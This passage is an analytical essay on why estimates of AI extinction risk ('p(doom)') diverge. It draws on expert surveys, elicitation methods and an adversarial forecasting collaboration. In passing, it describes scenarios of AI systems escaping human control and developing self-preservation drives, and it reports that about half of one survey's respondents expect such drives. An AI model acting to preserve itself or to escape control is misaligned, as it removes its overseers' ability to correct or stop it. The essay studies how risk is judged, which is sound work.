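# How much disagreement about AI risk comes from unstated assumptions about context

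## What does it mean to say that a disagreement rests on an unstated assumption?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it may become. Some expect societies to manage advanced systems much as they managed earlier technologies, with accidents and corrections along the way. Others see a serious chance that such systems will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many express their view as a single percentage, nicknamed "p(doom)". Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though studies define it differently.

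A 250-fold gap suggests that the two sides may not be talking about the same thing, and Lohn thinks imprecise terms may account for some of it. More generally, anyone who answers a question about AI risk makes many unstated assumptions, such as which AI system is meant and by what date. Together, these assumptions are the unstated context of the answer. If two people make different assumptions, their numbers can differ even though they agree about everything that matters, and the dispute should disappear once both state their assumptions. If they still differ when they answer exactly the same question, the disagreement is substantive, and better wording will not remove it.

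Suppose Ruth says there is a 20% chance that "AI will cause a catastrophe", and Joel says 3%. That claim leaves at least seven things unspecified, and different assumptions about any one of them could lead to different numbers.

| What the sentence leaves open | Ruth may be thinking of | Joel may be thinking of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | A future AI better than people at nearly all work | Chatbots and coding agents like today's |
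| Date | Any time this century | The next ten years |
| Deployment | AI agents with money, internet access and laboratories | A tool whose output a person checks |
| Human response | Governments and companies carry on as now | The first bad accident brings strict rules |
| Outcome | A million deaths | The end of humanity |
| Cause | Any disaster AI contributed to, including a terrorist's use of it | Only an AI acting against its operators' wishes |
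| Objective | Keeping humans in charge, so a peaceful loss of control counts as a catastrophe | Keeping people alive and well, so it does not |

The assumption about how people will respond to the risk is probably the easiest of these to miss. Ruth's 20% may be a warning about what happens if nobody acts, while Joel's 3% already assumes that people will act. The objective differs from the other assumptions because Ruth and Joel could each say what they want to protect and still disagree about whether it is the right thing to protect.

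Careful writers also overlook these details. Lohn first describes the worried group's 25% as the probability of an existential catastrophe, then some pages later as the probability of extinction by 2100, which is a narrower outcome and adds a deadline.

The word "probability" can also mean more than one thing. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If the question is how sure you can be that a star will come up, the answer is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. If the question is how plausible a star is, the answer is 4/6, because as many as four sides might have one. If the question is your best guess at the odds, the answer is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star. Someone who says "20%" about AI could be answering any of these questions.

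Lohn then describes an expert's view as three shares that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will come (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is C/(C + N). If the sceptics' shares were 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, their probability would be 0.1%. If the worried group's were 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, theirs would be 25%. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. But these shares are hypothetical, and Lohn acknowledges that nobody asked the two groups for theirs. Even with these shares, the groups would have a real disagreement about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much anybody knows.

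### Three ways for two numbers to differ

A standard rule of probability helps to sort the possibilities:

P(H) = Σₛ P(s) × P(H | s)

H is the harm in question, and s is a scenario, or a described course of events, such as slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. P(s) is how likely a person thinks a scenario is. P(H | s) is a conditional forecast, the probability of the harm if the scenario happens. Under the rule, multiplying the two for each scenario and adding up the results gives the overall probability of the harm.

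With only two scenarios, rapid and slow, a person's overall number comes from three beliefs. Here are three versions of Ruth and Joel.

| | P(rapid) | P(H given rapid) | P(H given slow) | Number reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same beliefs, different question: Ruth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Same beliefs, different question: Joel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2.9% |
| Different weights on the scenarios: Ruth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10.5% |
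| Different weights on the scenarios: Joel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2.9% |
| Different conditional forecasts: Ruth | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 9.7% |
| Different conditional forecasts: Joel | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.3% |

Joel and Ruth both believe there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, a 20% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Both should therefore put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, and Joel answers 2.9%. Ruth, who thinks about rapid progress all day, hears the question as "if progress is rapid, how likely is a catastrophe?" and answers 20%. The 17-point gap would disappear if both answered the same question, in either form, so it comes entirely from hidden context.

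Now suppose Ruth and Joel answer the same question but disagree about how fast AI will advance. Ruth puts the chance of rapid progress at 50%, and Joel puts it at 10%. When they spell out the scenarios, they find that they agree about what rapid progress would bring and what slow progress would bring. But they are still 40 percentage points apart on how likely rapid progress is. This is a real disagreement about the future that was hidden in their headline numbers, and events should settle it by 2030.

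Stating the scenario does not reduce Ruth and Joel's disagreement when their conditional forecasts differ. Both put the probability of rapid progress at 0.3, but Ruth thinks rapid progress would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe and Joel thinks 2%. Because they agree about the risk if progress is slow, their overall estimates are only 8.4 percentage points apart. If they both assume rapid progress, their estimates are 28 points apart.

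If a researcher asks Ruth and Joel only for conditional forecasts, their answers will match perfectly whether they share all their beliefs or expect different futures. To tell these two cases apart, the researcher also has to ask how likely they think each scenario is.

Real people differ in several ways at once, so there is no single answer to how much of the gap between their forecasts comes from each difference. For example, Ruth might put the chance of rapid AI progress at 50% and the chance of catastrophe if it happens at 30%, while Joel puts them at 10% and 2%. Both put the chance of catastrophe under slow progress at 1%. Ruth's total risk is then 15.5% and Joel's is 1.1%, a gap of 14.4 percentage points. If Ruth first adopts Joel's view of how likely rapid progress is, her total drops by 11.6 points, so the pace of AI seems to account for most of the gap. If she first adopts his view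 of how dangerous rapid progress would be, her total drops by 14.0 points, and adopting his view of the pace then lowers it by only 0.4. Averaging the two orders attributes 6.0 points to the pace and 8.4 to the danger. This is a sensible convention, but it isn't the only possible one, and any breakdown of real forecasts has to choose one.

The scenarios also need the right amount of detail. Ruth might take "rapid progress" to mean machines that outdo every scientist, while Joel takes it to mean much better office software. Part of their 28-point gap would then still come from unstated context, and a fuller description would shrink it. But a scenario that specifies whether the harm occurs is too detailed, because agreement within it is uninformative. If the scenario is "progress is rapid and an AI-designed virus then kills most people," Ruth and Joel will agree completely on the chance of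 catastrophe because the scenario includes one, and all their disagreement will be about how likely the scenario is.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Philosophers have long worried about arguments that only seem to be about the world. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from an old example of William James's. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

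Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. One of his cases comes very close to a dispute over unstated context. Two people argue over whether Michael Jordan is tall, and one means tall for an academic while the other means tall for a basketball player. Both know what "tall" means, but they are comparing Jordan to different groups and neither has said so.

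His test, which he calls the method of elimination, starts by barring the contested word. The two sides then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that is part of the original dispute and on which they still disagree about more than words. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing on it, either way, would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original sentence too. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly substantive or has a substantive dispute close by; otherwise it was verbal. For example, people arguing about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without using that word, about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. In an argument about whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find anything left to disagree about once "planet" is barred.

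Ruth and Joel can do the same with "catastrophe". Perhaps Ruth counted anything that kills a million people and Joel counted only extinction. If they now agree on the chance of each outcome, they never had a dispute about AI. If Ruth still gives extinction 10% and Joel gives it 1%, they do disagree about AI, and they can now state the disagreement more precisely.

Chalmers offers this test as a heuristic with exceptions. Many disputes are partly verbal, so the test will often narrow a disagreement without removing it. It can also fail when there are no other words for the disputed concept. If a language's only moral word were "good", barring that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with especially basic concepts, but differences of objective may involve some of those. If people arguing over whether a peaceful loss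 of human control would matter couldn't use "catastrophe", "harm" or "bad", they might have few words left to state their disagreement.

Chalmers holds that whether a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about. So we can't say whether the AI risk debate as a whole is merely verbal, but we can ask how often, and to what extent, particular disputes within it are. He also notes that agreement can be merely verbal. Ruth and Joel might both put the risk at 3%, with Ruth meaning extinction and Joel meaning a million deaths, and discover that they disagree widely once they explain what they meant, so making assumptions explicit can reveal disagreements as well as resolve them.

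Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a philosophical dispute really is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over. Wrongly diagnosing a dispute as merely verbal would therefore end an argument that people need to have.

Barring disputed words, so that people have to restate their claims without them, exposes only some of the unstated assumptions in disagreements about AI risk. In the sentence "AI will cause a catastrophe", people can bar "AI", "cause" and "catastrophe". But no word in the sentence stands for the date or for what governments will do, so someone has to think of those details and ask about them.

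Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002), in *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, make a similar distinction between uncertainty about determinate facts, which they call epistemic, and uncertainty in language. They observe that earlier classifications in ecology had dealt almost entirely with the first kind. On this division, the Ruth and Joel who share all their beliefs have a problem of language, which they can resolve by rewording the question. The other two pairs need evidence, because their problem is one of fact.

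### Measuring how far the gap closes

This suggests testing real people by making the assumption explicit, asking them again, and measuring how much the gap between their answers closes. The share that closes is the reduction in the gap divided by the original gap. It is 100% for the Ruth and Joel who share all their beliefs. It can also be negative, as with the pair whose gap grows from 8.4 points to 28 once they both suppose rapid progress.

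The test requires some form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from experts. Organisations use it when they face critical decisions and the data are missing or uninformative, according to *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022). The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists specifying a well-defined question among the steps that every method requires.

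That step is harder than it sounds. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to estimate 14 future quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and starfish numbers. Participants answered privately, discussed their group's anonymous answers by email through a facilitator for ten days, and then answered privately again. Although the agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity beforehand, two of the 14 turned out to be ambiguous, which seems to have made the answers vary widely.

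Discussion can help people correct mistakes in their estimates. One group discussed how many crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral-eating species, surveyors would count per two-minute tow at a certain reef. One participant had answered 60. During the discussion they apologised, mentioned that coral cover was around 40%, and changed their answer to 0.6, apparently having mixed up a count with a percentage. The surveyors' eventual figure was 0.14. Another participant lowered their estimate to 4 after realising that the reef was not where they had thought. Both revisions narrowed the spread of estimates, but the second corrected an error of fact that no rewording of the question would have prevented.

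In a study by Hemming and colleagues, 36 of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate became more accurate overall. The researchers say that very large improvements usually come from removing ambiguity, but they had no control group, so they cannot rule out that a second look alone would have helped as much. Any before-and-after comparison of AI forecasts has the same problem if it lacks a group who simply reconsidered.

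The two rounds come from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation were testing in the 1960s. In a Delphi study, panellists answer questionnaires in rounds, usually anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half are invited to defend or reconsider them. Those panellists may discover that they had read the question differently from everyone else, or they may conform to the group. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions in most cases converge markedly, chiefly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rises on questions where it can be checked. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of answers about AI catastrophes, so convergence alone is weak evidence that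 the panellists had been answering different questions.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to agree on what they dispute and what evidence would change their minds. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on his own attempts, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls one with Ralph Hertwig that was at times unpleasant and needed an arbiter, Barbara Mellers. Their dispute was partly about the meaning of a word. The question was whether people who judge "A and B" more likely than A alone are reasoning badly or taking "and" to mean something the experimenters did not intend.

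Kahneman's work with Gary Klein is closer still to the case of Ruth and Joel. Klein was known for admiring expert intuition and Kahneman for documenting its failures. Each was right about some settings, and after six or seven years they agreed on three conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust. Specifying the setting resolved a good part of their old disagreement, but Klein remained an admirer and Kahneman a critic, a difference Kahneman puts down to taste.

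Kahneman expects few minds to change even in collaborations that go well. In his experience, people who have accepted an experiment as a fair test of their view find a reason why it wasn't one within minutes of seeing an unwelcome result. He thinks people mostly believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion. If he is right, a disagreement that survives long discussion does show that the two sides hold different beliefs, but the arguments they give for those beliefs may not be why they still disagree.

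Several studies of AI risk compare subject experts with superforecasters, generalists with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters usually know less about AI than the experts, but they have had far more practice at answering precisely worded questions and finding out how accurate they were. In one study that Lohn cites, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The question specifies the outcome, the cause and the date, but each forecaster has to work out privately what systems people will have built by then and what they will have done to control them.

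## When experts give different risk numbers, are they answering the same question?

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Hubinger's forecast was careful for a P(doom) estimate, because he gave an outcome, a cause and a deadline. He did not say which systems he had in mind, or what he expected governments and companies to do in the meantime.

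Other statements circulating that autumn left more unstated. Two appear in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a third in the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and a fourth in Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
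| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | None given |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | None given |
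| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not unreasonable" | "Doom" | None given | None given |

Williams's figure is seven times Hubinger's, but one person could hold both. Suppose someone sees a 15% chance that nobody regulates or slows AI, a 70% chance of extinction within three years if nobody does, and almost no chance of extinction otherwise. Their overall estimate would be about 0.15 × 0.7, or 10.5%. Irving's 50% is harder to compare. If he was thinking of the next two centuries, he might put the risk over the next decade lower than Hubinger does.

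Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) at OpenAI, joined the company's board that same week and described a different outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment". He added, "If that happens then most people could die." He therefore expects loss of control under that condition, and describes mass death as a possible result. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also quotes Christiano on loss of control, but its headline could easily lead a reader to think he was endorsing Hubinger's estimate of extinction.

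Details also get lost when other people repeat a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 4% by 2030. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. It then gives 14.4% as AI researchers' estimate of extinction risk, although the survey asked about extinction and severe disempowerment together.

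### What critics of P(doom) object to

Harford, an economist and columnist, applies the work of Philip Tetlock to P(doom). Tetlock found that expert forecasters are often too vague to be held to account, and his remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's forecast is measurable and has a deadline, but Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Survival would not settle much either, because a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% also expects people to survive.

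Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take, which turned out to be laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two people who both put AI risk at 10% may agree on very little if one imagines an engineered virus and the other a slow surrender of control.

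Shendruk objects more bluntly, calling P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." She thinks better methods would not improve it, because there are no data to put into them. Her objection is about evidence, so a more precise question would not answer it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes much of the criticism, including that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom, but maintains that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities. This limited claim seems right, because people who decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster have to act on some view of how likely it is, whether or not they write the number down.

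Precise wording makes it possible to tell when a disagreement is real. Harford reports results from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. Anyone who accepts that figure must give at least 10% to the project's 2050 outcome, which is broader and has a later deadline. The disagreement is therefore larger than a direct comparison of the percentages shows. The forecasts could be reconciled only if they rest on different unstated assumptions, such as how people will respond.

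### Separating belief from plausibility

Lohn's policy brief proposes a different solution. Experts would still give a probability, but they would also rate how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn calls the first rating Belief. One minus the second rating is Plausibility, which is how much room the evidence leaves for the catastrophe.

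For rolling a star on the die, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 comes from the three sides nobody has seen. If someone revealed those sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability of rolling a star.

A percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn shows that an expert who says 25% may have good evidence on everything relevant, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. An expert who knows almost nothing can report the same probability with Belief at 0.1% and Plausibility at 99.7%. A third may misuse the word "probability" to mean that the evidence for catastrophe amounts to 25% and there is none against it. Axios reports that inside an AI lab a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people would interpret it like a 10% chance of a plane crash.

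The ambiguity matters a good deal when someone combines forecasts. Lohn imagines two independent experts, one 15% confident of catastrophe and the other 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and combining their forecasts raises Belief to 32%. If those percentages instead represent evidence against catastrophe, a standard rule (Dempster's) gives a combined figure of about 4%. The result differs eightfold depending on an assumption neither expert stated.

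Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence sometimes give strange results, and that analysts have had much less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. He also sets aside the question of how much destruction counts as a catastrophe, so two experts could answer all his questions and still be thinking of different events. He knew of no attempt to use the method on AI risk, so we can only guess whether it would narrow any real disagreement.

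### One survey, several wordings

Better evidence about wording comes from an older survey, conducted in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The survey team, mostly at the organisation AI Impacts, expected wording to matter and gave randomly chosen respondents different versions of some questions. Everyone estimated how good or bad human-level AI would be in the long run, and most also received one of three questions about extinction.

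| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of human-level AI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

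The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI advances in general gave 5%. The first figure is too high relative to the second, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. A war fought with AI weapons is another. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should have been similar. The means differed by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors based on the published spreads, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. The 2022 survey had the same medians, though far fewer respondents answered these questions.

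The narrower question may have drawn a higher answer because mentioning loss of control brought to mind a route to disaster that respondents hadn't considered. That would be an error in judgement, as when people judge "A and B" more likely than A alone. Or some respondents may have misread the question as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI. That is a different question, to which a higher answer is reasonable, and clearer wording would prevent the misunderstanding. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

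The question about long-run impact is odd in the opposite way. Its mean was the lowest of the four, even though extremely bad outcomes include extinction and respondents were told to assume that human-level AI would exist, which should raise the figure. The format may explain this, since respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Some may also have counted a permanent loss of human power as less than extremely bad, which would be a difference of objective.

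Adding a 100-year deadline to the question made little difference to researchers' answers. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Perhaps most respondents were already thinking of this century. An unstated date seems to matter less in a survey of researchers than when a newspaper puts a three-year forecast next to an undated one.

Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half the versions of the question listed work on bias in AI models among the examples. The answers with and without that example were statistically indistinguishable.

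The format of an answer can matter far more than any of this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes what seems to be the same study and puts the factor at 750,000. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered as "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, must have given something like 1 in 15 million. Specialists used to probabilities may be steadier. But most members of the public evidently have no settled number in mind for a question to bring out. (The post's main complaint, in *A major flaw*, is that the panel's organisers asked what share of panellists would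 pick each scenario and reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities.)

### When will machines do everything?

Grace and colleagues found an even stranger gap in forecasts of when AI will overtake people. One group estimated when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

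An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job or nearly every job. So the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a view about technology. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and the surveyors say they don't know the cause. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The version about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make people consider manual work, patients and hospitals more than the phrase "every task" does. Respondents may also have slipped into predicting adoption despite the instructions.

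Forecasts also depended on how people expressed the date. People who chose a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while those who chose a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds a third method. Respondents estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and the researchers extended that rate forward. This gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations when they asked directly.

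A forecaster's estimate of the risk over the next fifty years could easily depend on which of these futures the question brings to mind. Few would notice this, and people who think others share their picture have little reason to describe it. When the survey asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would do every task, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", although individual forecasts varied enormously.

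### Newer surveys and their questions

These results are now three years old, and Axios observes that leaps in AI capabilities in the past year alone have changed the conditions underlying everyone's estimates. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that she expected the results soon. That October, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming.

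*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a different opinion from the one measured in the 2023 survey, in which about 35% chose slower progress. Those respondents were choosing the pace of global progress that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change would affect all projects equally. Neither opinion is an estimate of risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may want to slow down because they find that risk intolerable, while someone who puts it at 30% may oppose slowing down because they think a less careful country would take the lead.

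*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the AI Impacts question on extinction or severe disempowerment and reports a median of about 50% among people arriving at a Harvard event, against 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which invites people to leave out any human attempt to intervene. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. Any of these differences could account for a good part of the tenfold gap, and the study can't separate their effects.

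The choice of survey questions also influences opinion. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an international survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was far less prominent in their answers than public debate would suggest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective.

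The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked and still worry most about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Dietterich's refusal raises a separate problem. If other sceptics also declined, the answers would come disproportionately from people who accept the questions' framing. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

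### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied what experts picture when they think about AI risk. He invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics. About one in ten was a safety researcher, and most of those came from one fellowship programme.

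Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement with the statement about turning AIs off averaged 1.3 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics.

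Many respondents didn't know the safety literature. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and 63% of the sample had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

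Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments rather than from rejecting them. His data are consistent with this but don't support it strongly. The strongest correlation between familiarity with a safety concept and a belief about risk was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in any of those beliefs. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. And 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, even though most were unfamiliar with the best-known argument for this.

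Some written comments suggest that the split comes from an unstated assumption rather than a belief people would defend. One respondent thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Two people could disagree about the off switch simply because one was thinking of a chatbot and the other of a far more capable successor. Field defined artificial general intelligence as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but the statements about tools and off switches refer only to "future AIs" and "our AIs".

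Other comments are plainly beliefs about what AI can become. One respondent thought that neural networks could never produce general intelligence, and another thought that intelligence and autonomy are independent. Naming the system would not change these beliefs. When Field asks whether future AIs will be tools without goals, the 37% who agree state their view openly. That view becomes unstated context only when they answer a question about catastrophe without mentioning their assumption that AI will have no goals.

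Measuring how much this matters would require asking people who see AI as a tool how dangerous it would be if it had goals of its own, and asking people who see it as an agent how dangerous it would be if it were only a tool. If the two groups gave matching answers under the same assumption, they would disagree only about which kind of AI to expect. Field did not ask these questions. He had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then rate the statements again. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between texts were not statistically significant. But with 87 people split across four texts, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The warnings also argued for a danger instead of asking respondents to suppose it.

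### How much of the spread wording accounts for

AI Impacts assigned question versions at random, so its results are convincing evidence that wording changes answers. But these differences in wording produced little of the disagreement. The group means for the three extinction questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, while the standard deviation among people who read the same version was between 22 and 26 percentage points. The version a person received accounts for about 0.6% of the total variation, calculated from the published figures.

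That does not measure how much disagreement comes from unstated context, which could be much larger. All three versions left respondents to fill in the AI system, its deployment and the human response, and two people can do that differently. An average over hundreds of respondents also can't show what any one of them had in mind. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. They may be picturing different AI systems, or the same system and disagreeing about what it would do. To find out, someone would have to ask them both the same fully specified question, and then ask each what he had been assuming before.

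## Did weeks of structured argument between sceptics and worried experts close the gap?

In April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk, gave them all the same precisely worded question, and spent eight weeks helping them work out why their answers differed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

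The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

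Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly met the arguments about AI extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, more time and better-informed opponents should bring the two sides together.

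### Twenty-two people and one question

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved the members of the concerned group.

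Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Either of two things would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse". Beginning before 2100, either annual world output stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million, and this lasts for at least a million years.

AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

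This wording specifies the date, the outcome and the cause, which Ruth and Joel had left open. It also specifies the objective, though not everyone would choose the same one. A plague that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors recovered, and neither would an AI that took permanent control of the world but kept people alive. Like the tournament's question, this wording doesn't specify the AI systems or the human response.

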